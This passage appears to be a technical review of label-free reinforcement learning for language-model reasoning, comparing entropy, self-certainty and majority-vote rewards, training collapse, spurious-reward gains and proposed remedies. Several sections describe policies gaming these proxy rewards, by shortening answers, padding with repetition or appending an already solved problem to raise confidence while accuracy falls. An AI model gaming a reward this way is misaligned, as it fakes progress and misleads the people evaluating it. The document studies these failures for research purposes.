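Li and colleagues needed even less training, only 10 or 20 steps on the 2024 AIME questions with 16 samples each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500 and from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME itself, a gain of four correct answers out of 30. They acknowledge that the original model often failed to function properly in their evaluation, so some of the gain surely came from fixing its output format. I think their showcase example is also weak evidence of better reasoning, because the trained model's solution, though marked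 correct, answers a different question from the one printed above it.

The recommended version of their formula weights each sampled response by p + 0.1, where p is the probability of the whole sequence. A 300-token response with a probability of 0.95 per token has a p of about 0.0000002, which is negligible next to 0.1, so every sample gets practically the same weight. Training this way is close to fine-tuning the model on its own outputs.

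Other experiments make it harder to attribute the gains to confidence itself. In Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, raising entropy, with no reward for correct answers, lifted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by some 25 points on MATH-500. If raising and lowering entropy both help the same family of models, much of the early gain probably comes from something that any small disturbance can fix, such as the answer format. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2.5-3B got much worse when Zhao and colleagues gave it random rewards. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding from one unlabelled example and about ten steps, on a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained from scratch on data screened for test questions. The screening rules out leaked test answers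 as the cause, but the model can't have learned much mathematics from ten steps on a single example.

### Short answers and repeated ones

The policy can score well on each formula in a different easy way. Whole-sequence probability multiplies numbers below 1, so every extra token lowers it. At 0.95 per token, a 20-token response scores 0.36 and a 100-token response scores 0.006. The policy can therefore raise its reward by leaving out the working. Li and colleagues observed shorter answers after training and took them as a sign of concise reasoning.

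Averaging over tokens removes this penalty but rewards padding with predictable text. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5. If the policy then repeats a stock phrase for another 100 tokens, at an entropy of 0.02 each, the average drops to 0.26. This improves the reward by almost half without improving the solution.

He and colleagues observed both patterns when they compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each. They trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on three competition sets. Whole-sequence probability led to answers that were too short. Token entropy and average log-probability led the model to pad its answers with repetition. Self-certainty and majority vote declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty is gentler because it compares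 each prediction with a uniform distribution rather than directly maximising the probability of the chosen text.

Agarwal and colleagues defined EM-RL with a sum over tokens, whereas He and colleagues used an average, so the comparison does not quite test the original method. Each extra token can only lower a summed score, so summing should favour short responses. Tests by Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this. When the reward was summed log-probability, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell. When the reward was averaged log-probability, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer and longer responses until training became unstable. Averaged token entropy worked even worse as a reward for the 1.5B model, which after a few updates produced the same character whatever the prompt. The 3B model reached about the same peak with token entropy as with self-certainty, but then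 declined steadily over two passes through the data, while the self-certainty run held level.

A policy can also exploit self-certainty. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed it with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen model assigned high self-certainty to that easy text, so the average rose while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current policy avoided this in their small-scale comparison. They conclude that it prevents such exploitation, but their own attempt to scale up suggests otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B already tended to finish a problem and start on an unrelated one, and this grew worse during training under the original Intuitor settings. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more rollouts to stop it.

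Wilson and colleagues give a reason to expect more trouble from confidence rewards than from majority voting. The errors of majority voting largely cancel across unrelated problems, but a reward for confident-sounding responses favours the same kind of text on every prompt, so its errors add up and a larger batch does not remove them. When they compared rewards on the same responses, the updates that favoured confident answers, including Intuitor's, matched the gold-label direction measurably less closely than the majority-vote update did.

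### What happens to calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. Ordinary training on text encourages this, because it rewards the log-probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose one of two answers is correct 70% of the time. A model that puts 70% on it gets an average reward of 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3 = −0.61. A model that puts 99% on it gets −1.39, because the penalty is large whenever the other answer is correct. An entropy reward instead averages the log-probability over answers drawn from the model's own distribution. Putting 70% on the answer still gets −0.61, but putting 99% on it now gets −0.06. This reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it doesn't penalize overconfidence.

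Accuracy can improve while this happens. Suppose a model answers 100 two-answer questions, giving its most likely answer 70% of the time on each, and that answer is right on 70 of them. A single sample is then correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If training raises the probability of each most likely answer to 99%, a single sample is correct almost 70% of the time, and a benchmark score would rise by nearly 12 points. Before training, a user could have seen that the model was uncertain by sampling a few more answers. After training, the samples nearly always agree, so the 30 wrong answers look like the 70 right ones and voting doesn't help.

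There are few direct measurements. When He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time with average log-probability as the reward, the model grew more confident both on problems it got right and on those it kept getting wrong. Zhao and colleagues had a more encouraging result on MATH-500, where self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better after Intuitor training than after gold-label training. But right answers can still score higher than wrong ones when the scores of both rise. Self-certainty did rise overall with Intuitor, so a threshold chosen before training would let more wrong answers through. The standard Intuitor runs on the small models also lasted only 58 updates.

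*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy also falls steeply when rewards are based on gold labels, mainly because of the tokens with positive advantages. It also finds that accuracy can keep improving without a loss of entropy. With gold labels, the fall is therefore a side effect that developers can limit, whereas a confidence reward directly trains the model to lower its entropy.

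RLSF is the exception because it is meant to improve calibration as well as accuracy. The model writes several chains of reasoning for a question, and these are ranked by the probability gap between the top two tokens in each final answer to produce preference data. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* reports better calibration even for models that were poorly calibrated at first, though it warns that merely selecting such models' confident outputs would amplify existing errors. The improvement is plausible for a model that starts out less confident than its accuracy warrants, because raising its confidence can bring it closer to its accuracy. The experiments covered arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the paper presents the method as an addition to RLHF, not a replacement.

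## Why these rewards help at first and later fail

Majority voting and confidence rewards usually raise a model's accuracy early in training and lower it later. In the late stage, which researchers call collapse, the proxy reward stays high or keeps rising while real accuracy falls. He et al. attribute both stages to sharpening, in which probability shifts towards answers the model already favoured. Wilson et al. object that this explanation describes one prompt at a time, whereas training changes a single set of parameters for many prompts at once.

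### How voting sharpens a distribution

If the reward r and the reference model π_ref stay fixed, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty, with its coefficient β, is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since the majority-vote reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 otherwise, the optimum multiplies the probability of each majority response by e^(1/β) and then rescales everything. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is

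$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^(1/β). He et al. then make the new policy the reference for the next round and repeat. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so these numbers are the same whether the majority is right or wrong. If it is wrong, a correct answer that starts at 0.30 falls to 0.16, 0.07 and 0.03.

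Each of these values describes an optimum that would take many gradient steps to reach with the votes held fixed. Real training recomputes the votes after each step, so the formula gives an upper bound on the effect of a single step. The bound can be very loose. At the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion, so the optimum would put practically all the probability on the majority answer.

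According to the theorem, p converges geometrically to 1, so the probability left for other answers eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. This assumes that the majority answer never changes and that training makes effective progress. The theorem's main statement defines effective progress as a rise in p at every step, which is too weak because the rises could keep getting smaller and p could level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger condition, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the current optimum.

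He et al. checked both assumptions by training on four MATH problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts each. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability, gained at each of the first ten steps, and reached about 99% by step 50. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same throughout training.

The theorem also assumes that the reference moves with the policy. If the reference were frozen at the original model and the majority stayed the same, the optimum for β = 1 would remain at 0.73 however long training ran. This matters less in practice, because the main experiments had no KL penalty, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse of majority voting by only about 40 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, that the penalty hardly restrains the policy because the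 factor at β = 0.005 is e^200.

There is only a proof sketch for confidence rewards. It requires that a more probable response always gets a higher reward, so that training makes it more probable still. Whole-sequence probability meets this condition, but He and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty does not. Average log-probability can also fail it when responses differ in length. For example, a response of 100 tokens at probability 0.95 each has a total probability of 0.006, and a response of two tokens at 0.5 each has a total of 0.25, yet the longer response has the higher average log-probability. The idea of sharpening probably still applies to these rewards, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

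### The rise and the fall

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same set of about 17,000 problems, using either majority-vote rewards or gold labels. Early on, the model trained with majority-vote rewards matched or beat the one trained with gold labels on all three competition sets. Later its accuracy fell, while its average majority-vote reward kept rising.

They then varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five different rewards. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Majority voting collapsed sooner with more rollouts per prompt, within 180 steps with 32 and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.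 Training did not collapse when the training set was very small.

Their single-problem runs used average log-probability as the reward and covered 25 MATH-500 problems. The model grew more confident in both right and wrong answers. Training didn't change whether the greedy answer was correct on 22 of the problems, but it changed two answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two problems that improved, the highest-scoring of the eight rollouts was usually correct even though the greedy answer was not. On the one that got worse, the highest-scoring rollout alternated between right and wrong.

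He and colleagues also discuss an explanation from *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the early gains to learning the output format and the later decline to suppressing high-entropy transitional words that support reasoning. He and colleagues object that high entropy cannot be what makes a model reason well, because the base models they tested started with higher entropy than fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner. This conclusion seems hasty, since a base model may have high entropy because it is unsure of the format, while a fine-tuned model's remaining entropy sits at points where the solution could go in a different direction.

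### Collapse as a test of the starting model

Some models train for much longer than others before they collapse. With majority voting as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model fine-tuned on step-by-step reasoning from a much larger model, did not collapse during the run.

He and colleagues turn this into a measurement, the Model Collapse Step, which is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the rewards that gold labels would have given. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels, as expected. The collapse step predicted the gain on AIME 2024 at least as well as pass@k, the usual alternative, which measures how often at least one of k attempts is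 correct.

Developers could use this to choose a starting model with little compute. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven runs took 662 steps in total and about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training with gold labels. But seven models is a small sample, and they form two groups: three collapsed by step 22 and four after step 110. The correlation may mostly reflect the gap between these groups. It is also puzzling that smaller models outlasted larger ones in the same family, with Qwen3-1.7B staying stable for longer than Qwen3-4B.

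He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no gold labels. The training doesn't need them, but the 1% threshold does, because it compares each reward with the gold reward. A developer without labels would have to watch something else, such as a sudden rise in agreement.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. Suppose a model's single answers are right 45% of the time and its majority answers 60% of the time. If the majority answers never changed, training would raise single-answer accuracy to 60% and keep it there. Collapsed models do far worse. When a majority answer is correct, every reward on that prompt agrees with the gold label, so a model past the 1% threshold has a correct majority on fewer than 1% of its prompts. Many majority answers that were right at the start must therefore have become wrong, contrary to the theorem's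 assumption.

The majority answer can also change from wrong to right during training. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on a set of test questions, and its single answers were then right 68.1% of the time. A majority vote over 1,024 answers from the model before this training was right only 50.8% of the time. Zuo and colleagues' finding that the vote itself became more accurate also supports this.

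One of the single-problem experiments suggests how this could happen. He et al. took six problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong and trained on each one separately. Although the training reinforced wrong answers, it changed the model's answers to two unseen problems from wrong to right. These two were favourable test cases, since the model had also improved on them when it trained on them directly. Still, training on one problem clearly changed the answers to others, an effect the theorem does not include.

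### Errors that cancel

Wilson and colleagues build their explanation on this effect. For each batch of prompts, they compare the update that majority voting produces, G_mv, with the update that gold labels would have produced from the same responses, G_gold. They split the majority-vote update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1 - s)\, G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

Here s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that is missing, and E⊥ is the misdirection, the component perpendicular to the gold update. Shrinkage only shortens the step, much as a lower learning rate would, but misdirection changes what the model learns. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a shrinkage of 0.02 and a misdirection 24% as long as the gold update, so the combined update pointed about 14 degrees away from the gold one.

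Whether misdirection stays small depends on how the gradients from different prompts add up. If B vectors have equal length and an average pairwise cosine of ρ, their sum is √(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ)) times as long as one of them. The measured ρ was 0.022 for gold gradients on prompts where the base model's majority answer was correct. Even this weak similarity makes the sum over 256 prompts about 41 times as long as a single gradient, compared with 16 times if the gradients were unrelated.

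Suppose a quarter of the 256 prompts have wrong majorities, and each of these adds an error as long as a normal gradient. If the 64 errors are unrelated, their sum has a length of 8, about a fifth of the gold signal. With 10,000 prompts, that share would fall to about 3%. If the errors resembled one another as much as gold gradients do, they would still be 25% of the signal at 10,000 prompts, and larger batches would not reduce that share. In the real gradients, the average cosine between majority-vote errors was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as with a random reward.

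Most of a gradient is specific to its prompt, so even two gold updates from different halves of the same batch had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues therefore used this similarity as the baseline for comparing a majority-voting update from one half with a gold update from the other. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the similarity was 0.600 for majority voting and gold, compared with 0.606 for two gold updates. The gap was widest on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 0.399 compared with 0.438.

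From these comparisons they estimated the cosine for an unlimited number of prompts and got between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models. The estimate can exceed 1, the maximum for a true cosine, because it is a ratio. The estimates are less precise for the Llama models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the 95% interval extends down to 0.92, which corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees.

A wrong label on a prompt also has little effect on the model's answers to that prompt. In batches of 64 or more, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts that the model could have learned from with gold labels. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the majority-vote update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

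They then corrupted gold labels on purpose to separate the number of errors from their pattern. In one version they flipped labels at random. In the other they flipped the same share by a rule that applied to every prompt, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the estimated large-batch cosine with the gold update on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, together with some ordinary rewards:

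| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Cosine with gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold, 20% flipped by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold, 30% flipped by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | not defined | 0.98 |
| Intuitor | not defined | 0.90 |
| Response length | not defined | −0.42 |

Random flips made the update smaller without changing its direction, while the same number of flips by a shared rule turned it most of the way to a right angle. Length explains part of Intuitor's shortfall. After correcting for length, its cosine rose to 0.97 on this model but was only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models.

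The length rule is an artificial error, chosen because it would be consistent across prompts. Widespread misconceptions would be a more natural test, but Wilson and colleagues tested only on mathematics.

If the cancellation argument is right, training on majority votes can correct wrong majority answers on problems outside the training data. Wilson and colleagues tested this on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, 13 of the 66 (19.7%) had become correct, whereas resampling from an unchanged model would flip about 7% by chance. Only three of the 68 correct majorities became wrong. Three of these problems overlapped with the training data, and excluding them made little difference.

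Gold-label training still improved accuracy more. Over all 500 problems, majority-vote training raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from gold labels. But it raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6 points, from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 9.9 points for gold labels. In this run, majority-vote training therefore mostly brought single answers up to the accuracy that voting already had before training.

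The runs also lasted only 26 steps. Wilson and colleagues trained a single model and did not analyse a sharp rise in entropy after step 15 of the majority-vote run. Over the nine steps where they compared errors between updates, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The cosine between the errors of different steps averaged 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients. This bias is small, but it could accumulate over a run of 1,000 steps.

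### How far the two accounts conflict

Under both accounts, training repeatedly on a single prompt makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. He et al. confirmed their theorem in this setting, where the batch contained no other prompts that could counteract a mistake.

In the experiments on full datasets, Wilson and colleagues stopped after 26 steps, while the collapses that He and colleagues studied mostly took hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues also used larger batches. They estimate that for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the direction shared by gold gradients starts to outweigh the prompt-specific part at about 43 prompts. They used 256 prompts per step, while He and colleagues used 64 with the same model, so less of the error would have cancelled in each of the smaller batches.

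They do disagree about whether label-free training can go beyond the answers a majority vote would already find. The evidence favours Wilson and colleagues, and some of it comes from the other side's results, in which the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat its own earlier majority vote by 17 points. But voting accuracy on MATH-500 rose only slightly, which suggests that sharpening produced most of the improvement in that run.

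Nobody has settled why majorities later go wrong. He et al. say that the timing depends on how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness, and their comparison of models supports that. The batch-level account suggests a mechanism. A habit such as giving the same answer to every prompt is an error that all prompts share, so it would grow with each update instead of cancelling out. Researchers could test this by checking whether errors become more similar across prompts before accuracy falls, which would count in favour of the batch-level account.

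### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several deliberately poor rewards and tested it on MATH-500. Rewarding responses at random raised accuracy by 21.4 points, rewarding a particular wrong answer by 24.1, and rewarding the expected answer format by 13.8. Gold labels raised it by 29.1 points and majority voting by 27.1. On this model, majority voting therefore gained only about six points more than random rewards.

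Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a standard part of the group-relative update that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it. Clipping adds a correction that, on average, raises probabilities that have fallen below the lower limit and lowers those that have risen above the upper limit.

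Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a worked example in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be corrected in either direction. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only be corrected upward. Random rewards therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write, which is another form of sharpening.

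Researchers disagree about what the model was already likely to write before training on these rewards. Shao and colleagues point to useful habits from earlier training, such as Qwen's tendency to write out code as part of its reasoning. Wu and colleagues argue that the model was recalling test answers. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a more recent set of problems, which Qwen could not have seen, it completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

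Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards brought steady improvement and random ones did not, while rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model. This is good evidence that the gains from random rewards depend on what is in the test set. It is weaker evidence about the rewards in this report, because they trained on majority answers only when those answers were wrong. Long arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in ways besides being new to the model, and training on it worked only with partial credit for close answers.

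*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) partly answers this by using training datasets not listed among the sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It attributes the effect of clipping under random rewards mainly to changes in entropy. However, Wu and colleagues found leaked test problems, and using clean training problems doesn't rule those out.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account and identifies network layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen if the model had learned to solve it.

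A third explanation, compatible with the other two, is that the gains are measured from low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims a model reasons better, it should at least outscore the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format substantially lowers the scores of Qwen's base models, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to its score without that format. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, almost as much as training on random rewards did.

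These findings weaken much of the evidence for label-free rewards, since Zuo and colleagues' largest gains were for this same model on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and Qwen completed some of the AIME problems from memory too. There is some evidence for majority voting from other models. Zuo and colleagues reported a 15-point gain for a Llama model, and the gradient measurements include two Llama models. Still, a convincing test would compare the reward with a random one, on several model families and on problems written after the models were trained.

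### The same pattern in code

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, so programming is a useful check. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 competitive programming problems. They compared four confidence rewards with a reward for passing test cases, and measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

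The confidence rewards did well at first. Token entropy reached 16.6% at step 30 and average log-probability 15.1% at step 50, while the reward based on test cases reached 15.4% at step 100. After that, the confidence runs levelled off or declined. Self-certainty fell furthest, to 9.3% by step 200.

All four rewards shortened the model's average response, from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with 5,300 under the test-case reward. Repetition also increased. These results differ from the mathematics experiments by He and colleagues, in which averaged rewards produced padding and self-certainty was among the most stable rewards. A likely reason is the starting model, which had learned to write long chains of reasoning with many uncertain passages. Cutting those passages quickly raises average confidence.

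Calibration also worsened. After 105 steps of self-certainty training, the model's confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and it separated them less well than it did after training on test cases. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH-500, but their runs were shorter. In mathematics, with the top-two gap as the reward, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts also fell, from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. A model that had only become more decisive about its best answers could lose some of these rare successes, but its single-answer accuracy should not have fallen, as it did on code.

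Jin and colleagues also tried confidence training as a warm-up before training on test cases. When they switched to test cases at step 50 of the self-certainty run, 40 more steps brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as training on test cases from the beginning. When they switched at step 105, accuracy reached only 12.0%, although the token-entropy run recovered to 14.8% from the same step. A short warm-up might reduce the labelled training needed, but it did not produce a better model. Jin and colleagues left majority voting out of the comparison because it is hard to tell whether two programs are equivalent without running them.

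## Ways to delay or prevent the collapse

Since tuning the training settings only postponed collapse, researchers have tried changing the training problems, the method for choosing the pseudo-label, and the reward itself. Most of these changes cannot correct a majority that is already wrong. Extra rollouts cannot correct it either, because they only make the vote more certain to return the answer the policy already favours. This may partly explain why training collapsed sooner with 32 rollouts per prompt than with 16. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that detecting whether the favoured answer is wrong generally requires information from outside the policy.

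### Training on fewer problems

The simplest remedy is to train on fewer problems. He et al. drew subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from their usual collection and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 steps, with majority voting as the reward. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

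After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half that for 512 problems. He and colleagues suggest that the small set makes the model overfit a few problems without changing its general behaviour. But they measured the divergence on the training problems, so it is weak evidence of how the policy changed elsewhere.

A simpler explanation is that training on a small set largely stops by itself. At 32 prompts per step, each problem was used 600 times in the 32-problem run and about 38 times in the 512-problem run. The majority-vote reward on the small set quickly approached 1, and once all the rollouts for a prompt give the same answer, every advantage for that prompt is zero. A larger set has more prompts whose rollouts still give different answers, and these prompts keep changing the policy.

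Test-time training, in which the model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer, often uses small training sets. He et al. trained a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, an American school competition. The majority-vote reward and true accuracy rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. The same model trained on 17,000 problems showed the usual rise and fall in accuracy.

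Test-time training has been described as a safe use of these rewards, but later results show exceptions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* compared four methods on five models and six benchmarks, and reported accuracy at the end of training instead of at its peak. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, all four methods collapsed with both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both models had started with less than 1% accuracy on that benchmark, so using a small set may not prevent collapse when a model almost never finds the right answer.

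He et al., however, trained a policy on 32 problems for which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. The majority answer became right for one or two problems in some early steps, but for none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved anyway. The policy can't have learned the right answers to these problems from such rewards, so it probably learned something more general, such as finishing its solutions in the expected format. The experiment had no random-reward control, and Shao et al. had already seen a 24-point gain on another Qwen model from rewarding a wrong answer.

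### Choosing the label differently

A policy that gets one wording of a question wrong might get another wording right. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), first released as Co-Reward, uses this idea. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, paraphrases every training problem. The policy answers each version eight times, and its majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. Training stayed stable on the 7,500 MATH problems but still collapsed on a set of about 14,000 competition problems.

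An example from the same paper suggests why paraphrasing isn't enough. A model trained with plain majority voting correctly calculated that m = 109, n = 33 and m + n = 142, but gave 0 as its final answer. If a policy answers 0 to every question, its answers will still match when the questions are reworded.

Some of the benefit may also come from having twice as much data. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 89.8% after training with plain majority voting on the original MATH problems, 93.5% with the originals and paraphrases together, and 93.7% when each version's labels came from the other. On MATH-500, exchanging labels added one point over plain majority voting on the combined data for this model and about two for a small Llama model.

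A second version of Co-rewarding takes its labels from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the policy. After each step, the teacher's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's, about 1% at the start of training and almost nothing by the end. A flaw in the policy must therefore persist for many steps before it can affect the labels.

The speed of the teacher matters. With a frozen teacher, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels hardly changed. When the current policy supplied the labels, as in plain majority voting, their accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With the slow teacher it rose steadily. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the 14,000 competition problems:

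| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.2 | 71.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| Gold labels | 85.1 | 83.6 | 52.9 | 20.6 |
| Plain majority vote | 64.1 | 73.4 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Paraphrases | 75.9 | 73.8 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Slow teacher | 91.9 | 77.8 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Paraphrases and slow teacher | 90.5 | 79.2 | 49.0 | 15.1 |

Gold labels remain clearly ahead of the slow teacher on the three test sets harder than GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the slow teacher wins on GSM8K itself, but the untrained model probably had trouble with the answer format there, since it scored 26% on these school word problems and 71% on the much harder MATH-500. The runs lasted only about 300 steps, too few to show whether a slow teacher prevents collapse or delays it. If the policy keeps making the same error, the teacher will eventually learn it.

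Another approach, used in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is to weight each rollout's vote by the policy's confidence, averaged first over the tokens in each reasoning step and then over the steps. Two votes outweigh three only if their average confidence is more than 1.5 times as high, so the weights mostly matter in close votes. The method also divides the rollouts into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own label, chosen by a weighted vote over a random resample of all the rollouts. When the vote is close, different subgroups can get different labels, so more than one answer can earn a reward.

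Qwen3-8B averaged 62.2% over four mathematics benchmarks with this method, compared with 58.2% for plain majority voting. Removing either the weights or the subgroups lowered the AIME 2024 score by about five points. However, Wang and colleagues found that label accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had risen only from 25.4% to 30.7%, leaving over two-thirds of the labels wrong. Confidence weighting can't correct a wrong answer that is both popular and given with high confidence.

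Training can also give less weight to labels backed by weak majorities. The method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* trains on pairs of rollouts, one that matches the label and one that doesn't. When the winning answer has a small share of the votes, the method focuses on pairs that the policy already ranks the way the label does, which makes the update gentler. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, training with plain majority voting cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%, while this method raised it to 45.3%. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings, including the two in which every method collapsed. The paper notes that vote share measures how stable a label is, not whether it is right. A wrong answer with 95% of the votes therefore still gets nearly the full update.

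### Keeping solutions varied

Majority voting can also eliminate the alternative answers that might later correct a wrong majority. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with plain majority voting. Afterwards the model scored 16.7% whether it had one attempt at each problem or 16, so it solved the same five problems every time and never solved the other 25. Before training, it had solved 32.4% with 16 attempts.

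Their alternative, EVOL-RL, adds a bonus for novelty. A separate program turns each solution into a vector and measures how similar it is to the others. The novelty score ũ runs from 0 for the most typical solution to 1 for the most unusual, with separate scales for rollouts that match the majority answer and rollouts that don't. The reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if the answer matches the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

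and −1 for a response without a valid numerical answer. Even the most original minority solution scores below every majority solution. In the earlier example with four 12s, three 15s and one 9, suppose the novelty scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 among the four majority rollouts and again among the other four. The most novel 15 then gets an advantage of at best −0.65, and the least novel 12 gets +0.65. The correct answer still loses ground, only more slowly than under plain voting. EVOL-RL also rewards entropy directly and loosens the upper clipping limit, so that rare but high-scoring responses can gain probability faster.

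After training on AIME 2024, the EVOL-RL model scored 17.1% on AIME 2025 with one attempt and 42.0% with 16, compared with 4.6% and 18.5% for plain majority voting. In a separate run on MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues looked at prompts where the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, the share of these prompts with at least one correct rollout fell from 45% to 38% under majority voting and rose from 45% to 56% under EVOL-RL. The EVOL-RL model therefore still produced correct answers to many of these prompts, though the reward cannot distinguish them from wrong ones.

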